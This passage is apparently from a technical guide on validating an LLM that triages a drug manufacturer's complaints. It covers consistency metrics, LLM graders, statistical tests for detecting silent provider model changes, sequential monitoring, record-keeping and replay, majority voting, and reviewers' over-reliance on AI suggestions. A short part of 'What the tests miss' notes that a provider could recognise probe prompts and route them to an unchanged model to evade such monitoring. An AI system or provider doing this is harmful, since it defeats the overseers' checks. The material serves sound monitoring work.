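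Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original. None stated in advance how large a difference it would still count as equal performance, and none released the case-by-case results for the tasks it relied on. When Singh tested two ways to compress the same model, the scores on 1,000 mathematics problems were 0.6 points apart, yet 9.1% of answers went from right to wrong and 8.5% from wrong to right. Testing for equivalence within two points would have required 2,730 problems. Singh also examined 1,707 public comparisons between compressed models and their originals. In 145 the accuracy was identical, and in 128 of those the two models got different questions right.

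Repeated runs help more when comparing two models than when estimating one model's average. Both models are tested on the same complaints, so much of the variance between cases cancels in the comparison. Each model's run-to-run variance remains, and averaging over repeats reduces its effect. In an example by Miller with 198 questions, going from one run to ten lowers the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5.

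Some studies do not repeat their runs. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) used an equivalence test with 635 paired cases and a five-point margin. One set-up matched GPT-5.2 within that margin, but another comparison, with Claude Opus 4.6, met only a seven-point margin. Each result came from a single run at temperature zero, so the intervals leave out variation between runs, as the paper acknowledges.

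The margin is a judgement about harm, which statistics can't supply. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) sets it at a fraction of the variation among human annotators, because people already tolerate that much. This is reasonable for the wording of a summary, but for dangerous complaints the manufacturer should start from the number of extra misses it could accept. A five-point margin would allow nearly five more missed complaints in every 100. The manufacturer could also drop the test for improvement, since nobody would object if the new model caught more.

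### Criteria for accuracy, agreement and dangerous cases

One average can describe very different systems. All three models below are 90% accurate.

| Model | Complaints always labelled correctly | Complaints always labelled wrongly | Complaints whose label varies | Chance that five runs agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | None | 100% |
| B | 84% | 4% | 12%, right half the time | 89% |
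| C | None | None | All, right 90% of the time | 59% |

Model A is perfectly consistent, so it misses the same tenth of complaints every time, and taking a majority vote over repeated runs would not help. Model C could miss any complaint, but if the system ran each one five times, the majority label would be right 99% of the time.

An average score can hide inconsistent results. Pinhanez and colleagues found that at a temperature of 1 the tuned Llama 3 8B scored almost the same in each of ten runs, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, although it answered only half the questions consistently. *GardenBench* (2026) cites a finding by Mehta that an agent's success rate can fall from 60% on a single run to 25% when it has to succeed in eight consecutive runs. If the agent had a 60% chance of success on every task, it would succeed eight times in a row on fewer than 2% of them, so it must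 have been reliable on some tasks and erratic on others.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure consistency separately from accuracy in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They ran agents built on 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task. Their consistency score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. It is 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four succeed and 0.04 if three do. Accuracy rose substantially across the models, but reliability improved only a little. The agents browsed the web or handled customers' bookings, and these tasks leave far more room for variation than choosing one of two labels.

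They also keep safety out of their overall score, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still have a good average. The same reasoning suggests three separate criteria for the complaint system, each of which it must meet:

| Criterion | Test | Example threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | A random sample of past complaints, five runs each, with serious and non-serious ones scored separately | The lower end of each interval is at least as high as the employees' measured rate |
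| Worst cases | 300 different complaints about dangerous events, five runs each | No run gives "not serious" |
| Agreement rate | The same random sample | All five runs give the same label for at least 95% of complaints |

Under the rule of three, passing the worst-case test gives 95% confidence that at least 99% of such complaints would go through five runs without a miss. The manufacturer should also work out how often a good model would fail the test. A model that missed each dangerous complaint in one run out of 1,000 would have only a 22% chance of passing all 1,500 runs. At one in 10,000, the chance is 86%. If the test is too strict, the plan can allow one failure and use more complaints, as with the pouches.

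The agreement criterion can't stand alone, because Model A would pass it perfectly.

The manufacturer may also need separate thresholds for different kinds of complaint. In the experiment by Ni and colleagues, GPT-4o's scores on preparing data did not vary from run to run for easy questions. On a scale where 1 means that runs split evenly between complete success and failure, its variation was 0.66 for medium questions and 0.81 for hard ones. A complaint that names an allergic reaction may be like the easy questions, and one that says "the tablets seem different" may be like the hard ones.

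### Where the test can mislead

#### Grading by another language model

A program can check a one-word label, but checking the sentence of reasons takes judgement, and companies often use a second language model for this. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* collects evidence that the second model's grades depend on which model is used, how its instructions are worded and the order in which it sees the texts.

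The evidence in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) comes from judging search results, but a judge of complaint summaries could have the same weaknesses.

Adding test cases doesn't remove a judge's bias. Suppose 1% of the reasons are wrong, and the judge catches 80% of those but also rejects 2% of the good ones. The measured error rate will be about 2.8% however many complaints the manufacturer adds. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) makes a related point about comparing systems. If a judge favours one system's style, that part of the error shrinks only when the evaluators add more judges. The manufacturer should have employees grade a random sample of the same answers, measure how often the judge makes each kind of mistake, and then correct the measured error rate or discard the judge.

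#### Unrepresentative cases

No formula can correct for test cases that differ from the complaints the system will receive. Suppose the model labels 98% of serious complaints and 90% of the others correctly. On a test set with equal numbers of each, its accuracy is 94%. If only 5% of real complaints are serious, its accuracy in use is 90.4%. Reporting accuracy separately for the two groups avoids this problem, but it doesn't measure how well the model labels complaints about a new inhaler, or complaints in Portuguese, if the test set contains none.

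The answer key can also be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in a customer-service benchmark because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Accuracy was significantly higher on those 26 tasks than on the full set. Some of the manufacturer's past labels will be wrong too, so at least two qualified people should check each test label without seeing the model's answer.

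Every run in the test also uses the same instruction. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) counts prompt wording as a source of variance separate from the cases and the repeats. An approved system has a fixed instruction, so the wording adds no variation from day to day. But the manufacturer can't assume that the test results would hold for an edited instruction.

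#### Rare severe errors

To show that the model misses fewer than one dangerous complaint in 10,000, the manufacturer would need to test it on about 30,000 different dangerous complaints without a miss. Few companies have that many, and repeating the ones they have would not substitute for new ones.

Researchers are developing ways to estimate the probability of outputs too rare to appear in ordinary sampling. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) tested two such methods on very small models of one to four layers. Repeated estimates for the same output agreed closely, but the size of the error varied widely between outputs, so an estimate could look stable and still be wrong. The methods cannot yet provide reliable evidence about a model that a manufacturer would use.

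The manufacturer can make better use of a limited number of cases by choosing ones where an error could cause serious harm. Experts can write realistic complaints about the worst events, such as a mislabelled dose or a contaminated injection, and vary the wording, language and amount of irrelevant detail. These cases can reveal faults that a random sample would probably miss. But because experts chose the cases, a result with no failures does not show how often the model would fail on real complaints, and the manufacturer should report it separately from the random sample's results.

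## Detecting changes in a model after approval

Approval tests show how a model behaved on the days the manufacturer ran them. A provider can change the servers behind a pinned version without announcing it, so the manufacturer has to look for changes itself, usually by examining only the model's answers.

### Re-running the approved test set

The obvious check is to rerun the approval test and compare the scores. This measures what the manufacturer cares about, but it takes many cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 90% to 85% (80% power), a manufacturer comparing two separate random samples at the usual 5% significance level needs about 680 independent complaints in each. For a fall to 88%, it needs about 3,800 in each.

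Testing on the same complaints both times reduces the number needed, as it does when comparing two models. If 7.5% of the labels went from right to wrong and 2.5% from wrong to right, about 310 complaints would be enough to detect the five-point fall.

An accuracy score also fails to reflect any change that leaves the labels correct. If the provider swapped in a model that gave the same labels for different reasons, accuracy would stay the same until a complaint arrived that the two models would label differently.

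### Comparing whole distributions of answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a way to test whether two collections of texts could have come from the same output distribution. The user chooses some prompts and collects several answers to each from both a reference and the service being tested. For an open model, the reference can be a copy on the user's own machine. For a closed model, it has to be the same service at an earlier date, so the manufacturer needs to store reference answers while the approved model is still running.

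The user then needs a measure of how similar two texts are. Gao and colleagues got the best results by counting the positions at which two answers have the same token, after padding short answers to a fixed length. If k is that count, the test statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is

MMD² = E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2 E k(x, y)

Here x and x′ are two reference answers to a prompt, y and y′ are two answers from the service to the same prompt, and E is the average over all such pairs. The first two terms measure similarity among the reference answers and among the service's answers, and the third measures similarity between the two sets. If both sets come from the same distribution, the terms cancel and the result is close to zero.

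Suppose k is 1 when two labels match and 0 when they don't, and the borderline complaint's probability of "serious" falls from 45% to 30%. Two reference labels match 50.5% of the time, two labels from the changed service match 58% of the time, and a reference label matches a label from the changed service 52% of the time. MMD² is 0.505 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.52 = 0.045.

Chance alone can produce a small positive value, so the last step is a permutation test. The user pools all the answers, then randomly splits them into two groups of the original sizes and recalculates the statistic, repeating the split and calculation, say, 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a value at least as large as the original value, the user concludes that the distributions differ.

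In simulations with 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against models with compressed weights or a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies a text as machine-made. It was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. When a model was trained further with one pass through 1,000 examples, the test detected the change more than half the time, even when the examples were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

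In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints, each of which is one model served by one company. The endpoints covered nine companies and four of Meta's Llama models, whose weights are public. The researchers flagged eleven endpoints, whose answers differed from those of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions of the published models. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and on Wikipedia prompts its Llama 3 8B was about as far from the published model as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Every endpoint from Azure and Together AI passed. The paper discloses that Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, and says that no provider saw the results before publication.

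The companies may have changed their services since the tests, and a flagged endpoint isn't necessarily worse. On programming problems, differences in maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) explained only about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences.

### Cheaper tests

Ten answers per prompt become expensive if a test runs every hour, so later researchers tried to learn more from each request.

#### Ranking answers against a local copy

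*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of whether a service is running the same model as a local copy. The auditor puts each of 100 questions to the service once and to the local copy 100 times, scores every answer by how highly the local model ranked its tokens, and finds the position of the service's answer among the 100 local ones. If the models are the same, that position is equally likely to be anywhere, so the test checks whether the positions are spread evenly across the 100 questions.

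The rank test beat the MMD test in most comparisons, but neither reliably detected 8-bit versions of two of the three models. The rank test also avoided one false alarm. Hugging Face's service left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every later character, and the MMD test flagged the service every time. When the researchers restored the space, the MMD test flagged the service 21% of the time.

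Honest hosts can also fail these tests because they choose their own temperatures, repetition penalties and hidden instructions. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) calibrated several tests to tolerate 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. With 200 requests, the MMD and rank tests then had no power to detect a host that secretly sent 10% of requests to a similar model.

Their own method measures how unlikely each answer is under the claimed model. It fits one temperature to the whole batch to account for the host's settings, then counts the answers that still seem too unlikely. Its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest endpoints, and it detected a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. It almost never detected the previous release of the same model when the answers were long and came from the developer's own platform. The manufacturer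 can avoid much of this difficulty by comparing a service's answers with its earlier ones, because the host's settings affect both.

#### Tracking token probabilities

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the prompt "x", request one token, and record the log-probabilities that the service reports for the most likely tokens. They average these over repeated requests and use a permutation test to compare the averages from two periods. The prompt can be meaningless because further training or compression usually changes weights throughout a model, which affects its output for almost any prompt.

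When researchers deliberately altered small models, the method could detect a change as small as a single step of further training. Hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for the MMD test and $332 for a 100-question benchmark.

The researchers also monitored 189 commercial endpoints for more than four months in 2025. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models and none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The changes remain unconfirmed. The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of those, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

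Many services don't report token probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter did. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer quotes an error message according to which reasoning models do not support token probabilities, although GPT-5.1 still returned some. According to another thread, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, the restriction dates back to o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

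#### Watching near-ties

In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) detect changes from the model's answers alone. They use the near-ties between tokens that make greedy decoding hard to repeat. They send many short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keep those that produce more than one answer. If the model then changes even slightly, one token usually becomes clearly more likely and the other stops appearing.

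Sampling at a low temperature makes small changes to tied logits easier to detect. Suppose a change raises one of two tied logits by 0.05. At a temperature of 1, that token's probability rises only from 50% to 51.2%, and detecting the difference would take about 25,000 answers from before the change and 25,000 from after it. At a temperature of 0.01, the probability rises to 99.3%, and ten answers would usually reveal the change.

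The researchers found near-tied prompts for about three quarters of 131 endpoints. In a separate trial, they monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and detected eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of these, in which the company had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different 14-billion-parameter model. The method costs about a thirtieth as much as the next-cheapest test that uses only the models' answers.

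This method fails when the service hides the model's reasoning, because the user can't see the first token. It also needs a temperature at or near zero, which the newest Claude and Gemini models no longer offer. Where the setting still works, the manufacturer can use the complaints whose labels varied during approval as prompts.

#### What still works on closed reasoning models

| Method | What the user needs | Works if the provider hides token probabilities and fixes the temperature? |
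|---|---|---|
| Re-running the test set | Complaints with checked labels | Yes |
| MMD test | Stored answers from the approved model | Yes |
| Rank test and API-TAIL | A local copy of the weights | No, because closed weights are unavailable |
| Token-probability tracking | Probabilities reported by the service | No |
| Near-tied prompts | A temperature near zero and a visible first token | No |

*You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) compares simple linguistic features of text. The same comparison is another option for the sentence of reasons, and it also needs only stored answers.

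The methods that still work need more requests, but they would be cheap to run for the complaint system. A weekly MMD test with 25 complaints and ten answers to each takes 250 requests, which would cost about 50 cents at Kimi K3.1 Pro's prices, plus any charge for reasoning.

### Controlling false alarms

A daily test at the 5% level gives a false alarm on 5% of the days when nothing has changed, or about 18 times a year. The token-probability study found about 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year. At that rate, only about one alarm in twenty would be real even if the test caught every change, and employees would soon learn to ignore the alarms.

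The manufacturer could make the threshold stricter by dividing the 5% by 365. This would keep the chance of any false alarm in a year to about 5%, but detecting the fall from 90% to 85% would then take about 1,900 complaints in each sample. A weekly test at the 1% level is a reasonable compromise. It needs about 1,000 complaints in each sample and gives a false alarm about once every two years.

Reusing a stored reference sample can also cause false alarms to cluster. If that sample is unusual, every later test compares the service with the same unusual answers. The reference should therefore be several times larger than each new sample.

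#### Sequential testing

A sequential test lets the manufacturer check the evidence after every complaint without raising the false-alarm rate. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) uses a version called testing by betting, in which an imaginary bettor starts with one unit of money and repeatedly bets that the model has changed. If it hasn't, no betting strategy makes money on average, and the chance that the total ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%, so an alarm set at 20 units keeps the false-alarm rate within 5% over the whole monitoring period.

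Suppose the complaint model was 90% accurate at approval and the manufacturer wants to detect a fall to 85%. Each correct label multiplies the bettor's money by 0.85/0.90, or 0.944, and each wrong one multiplies it by 0.15/0.10, or 1.5. At 90% accuracy, the average multiplier is 1. At 85%, the money typically reaches 20 after about 250 complaints. These must be new complaints with checked labels, which employees would produce anyway if they reviewed every output.

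The total usually shrinks while the model stays the same, which delays detection of a later change. After 1,000 complaints at 90% accuracy, it would typically be about 0.00002, and if accuracy then fell to 85%, the total would need about 1,100 more complaints to reach 20. A control chart called CUSUM, which dates from 1954, limits this delay by resetting the total to 1 whenever it falls below 1. With the alarm set at 10,000, CUSUM guarantees that false alarms are at least 10,000 complaints apart on average, and the fall to 85% takes about 750 complaints to detect. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats the monitoring of deployed models as a trade-off between false alarms and delay.

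Richter and colleagues tested their method on models whose safety training they had undone. The method detected the change with hundreds of prompts, and its false-alarm rate stayed below 5%. The user can also set a tolerance, which reduces how much each comparison counts as evidence of a change, so that a small, harmless shift doesn't eventually trigger an alarm.

#### Telling rounding noise from a real change

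Rounding differences vary with server load, so they make token probabilities fluctuate around a stable average. A new model causes a lasting shift in that average. In the token-probability study, GPT-4.1's probabilities in response to "x" fluctuated over two weeks, but their averages held steady.

The reference answers, like the approval runs, should therefore come from different days and hours. The manufacturer should also wait to see whether a change persists. The near-tie study counted a change only if the answers had been stable for at least four days and then stayed different for at least four more. The token-probability study required a jump to at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average.

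The pattern that Fu and colleagues found also helps, because rounding barely moves probabilities close to 0 or 1. If the clear complaint's probability of "serious" fell from 98.2% to 90%, the gap between its two logits would have shrunk from 4 to about 2.2. That change is nearly five times the 0.375 that Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty measured as an extreme shift in BF16, so rounding would be an unlikely explanation.

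A lasting shift could still come from new hardware or server software, with the same weights. None of these tests can identify the cause.

### What the tests miss

All these methods can miss a change that affects only inputs the manufacturer didn't test. A new safety filter might block complaints that mention an overdose, while every probe about cracked bottles gets its usual answer. The probes should therefore cover each product, language and type of dangerous event, and include photographs if customers send them. Single-token tests can also miss changes after the first token, such as a provider making answers shorter.

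Intermittent faults are easy to miss. In the worst hour of Anthropic's 2025 routing error, 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 were affected. A check that sent three requests in that hour would have had a 59% chance of missing the faulty servers.

A test that compares only neighbouring periods, like the one in the token-probability study, can miss gradual change because each small step may fall below the threshold. The manufacturer should therefore also keep comparing new answers with those from approval.

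A provider could also recognise a prompt such as "x" and send it to an unchanged model. Chauvin and colleagues point out that being caught doing this would damage its reputation more than an undisclosed update would. Using ordinary complaints as probes makes this evasion harder.

### After an alarm

The manufacturer should first save the evidence, because the provider may reverse the change within hours. The record should include the unusual answers, the time, the settings, and the model name and fingerprint that the service returned.

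The manufacturer should then rule out causes on its own side, such as an edited instruction, a new interface version or a date in the prompt template. If a second language model grades the reasons, that model may have changed instead. *Who Drifted* (2026) addresses this problem. The manufacturer can check by having the grader rescore stored answers from approval. If the grades differ, the grader has changed. If the fixed test cases still get their usual answers but accuracy on new complaints has fallen, the complaints themselves have probably changed.

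Whether to stop using the model in the meantime depends on the harm a wrong output could do. If the model's labels determine which complaints employees investigate first, employees should label complaints themselves until the retest is finished. If the model only drafts summaries that employees rewrite, the manufacturer can keep using it.

The retest should start with the 300 dangerous complaints from the approval plan. Running each one five times would cost about $3 at the same prices, not counting any reasoning. If the model passes all the acceptance criteria, the manufacturer records the change and why it is continuing to use the model, then collects a new reference sample. If the model fails, the manufacturer needs another approved version, or employees have to take over.

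Finally, the manufacturer has to check labels the model gave before the alarm. Going back to the last clean test may not be enough. If each weekly test has an 80% chance of detecting the change, there is a 20% chance that the change was already present at the last clean test, and a 4% chance that it was present at the one before. Employees should start with the complaints labelled "not serious", since a dangerous one among them may still need to be investigated.

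## Records, replay, generated code and human review

After an alarm, employees can recheck old labels only if the manufacturer kept them. Keeping records is one of several controls that allow the model's answers to vary but hold something around the model constant, such as a stored answer, a program that acts on the answer, or a person's approval.

### Records

To reconstruct one label, the manufacturer needs everything the model received and everything that came back.

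| What to store | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| The complaint and the full instruction, exactly as sent | Did a date or an edited line change the input? |
| Any past complaints or documents the system retrieved, in order | Which examples did the model see? |
| Model name, settings actually sent, fingerprint if there is one | Which configuration gave the label? |
| Every raw answer, including errors and retries | Did the system ask twice and keep the second answer? |
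| The label that the software extracted | Did the model choose this label, or did the software fill it in? |
| Time, reviewer, and the label before and after review | Did a person change anything? |

*Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) gives examples of misleading records. The study re-examined 2,957 runs in which AI agents, systems where a model calls software tools, worked on invented banking tasks. The logs gave a temperature of zero for Anthropic's models, but the software had never sent a temperature. When the software couldn't find a permitted label in an answer, it filled in the last one on its list, and the logs didn't mark these cases. If the complaint system did this with a list ending in "not serious", it would record every complaint as "not serious" when the model's answer had no recognizable label.

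Some systems store only hashes, which are short codes computed from a text, like checksums. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a hazard-analysis tool that does this by default, to avoid keeping sensitive text. A hash can prove that a stored prompt is the one the system sent, but Khatchadourian points out that a difference can't be explained without the text. The manufacturer should keep both the text and its hash. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends a tamper-evident ledger, in which later edits leave a trace.

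A good record often shows why an answer went wrong, for example because the complaint's second page never reached the model. But the record alone isn't enough to reproduce the answer, which would take the same weights, server arithmetic and random draws. Unless the service reported probabilities, the record also doesn't show whether the model gave a "not serious" label a 99% or a 55% chance.

Until the provider retires the model, the manufacturer can estimate that chance by sending the recorded input many times. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) does this for agents. Its software restores the recorded state before each step, reruns the agent from that point many times and measures how often the bad outcome returns. The step to blame is the latest one at which rerunning still significantly changes the outcome.

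### Stored answers

An exact-match cache returns the stored answer when the same request arrives again. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a version that hashes the whole request, including the instructions, model name and answer format, and looks for that hash among its stored answers. If it finds a match, it doesn't call the model, so the outputs are identical by construction.

One extra space in a complaint changes the hash, so the request goes to the model as if it were new. If the prompt contains the time or a complaint number, no two requests will match. A cache also repeats any wrong answer it has stored.

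Caching can make a test worthless. If the manufacturer runs each approval complaint five times with the cache on, it will get one answer and four copies, so the agreement rate will be 100% regardless of how much the model's own answers vary. It has to turn the cache off for approval tests and monitoring. Caching is also a problem when requests use a model alias, because the alias stays the same when the provider changes the model. Repeated complaints would then get the old model's cached answers, while new complaints would get the new model's answers.

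### Replaying an agent's run

Suppose the complaint system became an agent that looked up the lot's test results, searched past complaints and compared the expiry date with today's. A week later, the same complaint could get a different label because the laboratory had added a result, the search index had grown or the tablets had expired. Fixing the seed or using a batch-invariant kernel would not prevent this. Hydari and Iqbal recommend freezing the agent's environment, with database snapshots and recorded tool results, before testing whether the agent behaves the same way each time.

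Comparing only final decisions can hide much of the variation between runs. In Khatchadourian's data, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same decision in all three runs on 84% of 50 data-repair cases, but called the same tools in the same order on only 26%. In one case involving a negative trade price, all three runs ended in "quarantine", but only one called the tool that alerts a person. Conversely, GPT-OSS 20B used a fixed sequence of tools on three compliance cases but still changed its decision.

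*NovaFabric* (2026) explains that "replay" can mean two things. One is rebuilding the run from stored answers, which gives the same result every time. The other is sending the recorded inputs to a live model, which may answer differently. Shah observed exact repeats from a local model that handled one request at a time with a fixed seed, but Qi and colleagues' H100 test showed that the output can vary even when a request runs alone.

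A run can be rebuilt even if the model is nondeterministic. According to *Repair or Resample?* (2026), this requires a fixed program and configuration, program steps that always behave the same way, and a stored copy of every outside response that affected the run. The software must also check that each request matches the recorded one before it returns the stored response.

*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes such a system. Developers mark each point where the agent calls the model, calls a tool or chooses a route, and the software saves what went in and came out. In 20 replays of six recorded failures, nothing differed from the recording and the software made no model calls. The tests used simulated models, so they show that the replay mechanism works, but not that it captures everything in a real deployment. If a developer forgets to mark a clock or database, the replay reads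 the live one. If the new run makes more or fewer calls than the recorded one, the replay stops with an error.

Chronicle can also run one part live and replay the rest. In one of the six failures, an agent read a $1,000 order as 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. Developers can replay the model's mistaken request and run only the repaired order tool live to see whether it blocks the trade. Chawla and Koul made 192 small alterations to the repaired tools, and their tests caught every one that let the recorded unsafe action through. But 110 of the alterations had no effect that any test on those recordings could detect, because each recording covers a single input. The manufacturer could use this method to test a new rule for escalating complaints, but not a new model or an edited instruction, because stored answers don't show how the model would respond after either change.

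### Programs that a model writes once

A company can also have the model write a program, then validate the program and run it without the model. *Metadata-Driven AI* (2026) argues that the code then serves as the explanation, since an analyst can read, test and correct it.

In *Compiled AI*, Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues (2026) put each generated program through four checks: a security scan, a syntax check, a trial run and a comparison with known answers. In a test of 400 tasks that involved choosing a software function and filling in its inputs, the programs succeeded on 96%, and the checks caught all 16 failures before deployment. The finished programs repeated their outputs every time, while Claude Opus 4.5, called directly at temperature zero, did so 95% of the time.

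The method failed on 5,680 invoices with varied layouts and badly scanned text. A program without a model correctly extracted 20.3% of the key fields and only 10.1% of customer names, while the model extracted 80.0% of the key fields correctly. A hybrid, in which fixed code controlled the steps and called the model only to read each field, also extracted 80.0% correctly, but its readings could vary from run to run. Trooskens and colleagues conclude that code alone suits tasks in which every step has a definite answer.

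Free-text complaints are more like the invoices. A program that searched for "allergic" would miss "my throat closed up". The manufacturer could split the job instead. The model would fill in a short form (symptoms, dose, hospital visit), and a program would apply fixed rules to it, such as "any hospital visit is serious". The same form would always give the same label, and an inspector could trace the label to a rule. Draft Annex 22 probably wouldn't apply to the program, because it isn't trained on data, but it would still apply to the model.

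Checks on the form of a model's output catch impossible values but not plausible mistakes. In an insurance example by Trooskens and colleagues, a model reads a patient's body mass index (BMI) from clinical notes, and a program approves some patients only if their BMI is at least 30. The software would reject a BMI of 300, but if the model read 29 as 31, the program would approve a patient who doesn't qualify.

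Reviewing the code also takes skill. The generated programs averaged 23.8 on a standard measure of the number of paths through code, compared with 8 for human-written code.

For recurring jobs, *Good to Go* (2026) describes a similar method that records an agent's tool calls once, turns them into a template and fills in current values on later runs. This might suit a weekly complaint summary that always draws on the same databases.

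### Fixed formats and majority votes

A fixed answer format makes the model's wording consistent, but not its decisions. If the format allows only "serious" and "not serious", the model has to pick one even when the complaint is unreadable. The manufacturer should therefore add "undecided" as a third option and send complaints with that answer to an employee.

Majority voting tries to steady the decision itself. If a model labels a complaint correctly in 90% of independent runs, the chance that at least two of three runs are right is 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1, or 97.2%. Two such votes would also agree with each other 94.6% of the time, compared with 82% for two single runs. The gain depends on the model being right more often than not on that particular complaint:

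| Chance that one run is right | Majority of 3 runs right | Majority of 15 runs right |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97.2% | Over 99.9% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 78.7% |
| 45% | 42.5% | 34.7% |

A model that is 90% accurate overall is rarely 90% accurate on each complaint. Model B from the approval tests would stay at 90% with any odd number of votes, because the labels that varied were right only half the time.

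*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) reports how often two wrong answers to the same question match. On science questions with four options, they would match a third of the time if errors were spread evenly over the three wrong options. For two Qwen3 models, they matched 61% to 65% of the time with reasoning off and 74% to 77% with it on. The complaint system has only one wrong label for each complaint, so its errors always match. On a mathematics benchmark, voting over eight runs removed about a quarter of the errors, while the formula for independent runs predicts that three runs would remove 72%.

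Voting can also reduce accuracy. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested small models on hard science problems, using votes of up to 64 runs. According to Althoubi, voting lowered expected accuracy on 56.6% of the problems for one model and 65.7% for another. Agreement among a few runs did not identify these problems.

Polling different models helps only if they make different mistakes, and the evidence on whether they do conflicts. Tan, Sun and colleagues (*Too Consistent to Detect*, 2025) collected questions on which Qwen2.5-14B gave the same wrong answer in all 15 samples. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), by contrast, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

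The two figures measure different things. Tan and colleagues had the models answer in their own words and counted every question that the first model got consistently wrong, including those that the second got right. The Colombian study used multiple-choice questions and compared only models that had already failed on a question. Before relying on a second model, the manufacturer should measure how many of the first model's misses the second catches.

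A majority vote may be the wrong rule for a safety label. If the manufacturer sent a complaint to an employee whenever any of three runs gave "serious", a serious complaint with a 45% chance of that label per run would reach the employee 83% of the time, instead of 42.5% under a majority vote. This rule would also raise more false alarms, since a harmless complaint with a 2% chance per run would be flagged 5.9% of the time.

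### How well people catch a model's mistakes

Draft Annex 22 makes people responsible for a language model's output in non-critical work, and many companies treat an employee's approval as the final safeguard. Experiments show that reviewers often approve wrong output, especially when checking it takes expertise.

For *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) planted errors in greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports, then asked 2,784 online workers to check them. Workers caught 82% of mistyped numbers and about 77% of numbers taken from the wrong cell, but only 31% of errors that could be spotted only by understanding the rules for which figures count. Mislabelled complaints are closer to the last kind. If the model missed 20 serious complaints, a reviewer would leave about 14 uncorrected at the 31% rate, compared with about four at the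 82% rate.

Experts also defer to wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The researchers simulated the suggestions and made the first ten correct to build trust, so the drop in practice could be smaller.

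Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors 18 AI-drafted patient replies, four of which contained errors, according to PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. The doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, epocrates reports.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI's estimate. They abandoned a correct judgement for a wrong suggestion in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, and the AI's advice corrected a wrong judgement in only 29. The 7% is lower than the other rates but isn't comparable with them, because the 560 assessments include those where the AI was right.

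Review can work well when errors are easy to see. *For the record* cites evidence that review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Omissions are harder to find because the reviewer has to notice what is missing.

*Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* summarises an analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but slightly worse than the better of the two working alone. Having an employee approve a model's labels can therefore give better results than the old manual process but worse results than using the model's labels unreviewed.

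#### Making review more effective

Showing the model's reasons may not help. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reviews research that found explanations can increase over-reliance, and reduce it only when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task unaided. Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer also reduces over-reliance. The manufacturer could hide the model's label until the employee has entered their own, but the model would then save little time because the employee would do the whole job. A compromise is to hide the label for a random sample and for every complaint about a dangerous product.

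Beck and colleagues found that workers rejected fewer suggestions when they had to type in the right value, and that a bonus for accuracy made no clear difference. Workers who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. If a complaint form required a written justification for changing "not serious" but not for approving it, employees would be more likely to approve it.

#### Measuring the reviewers

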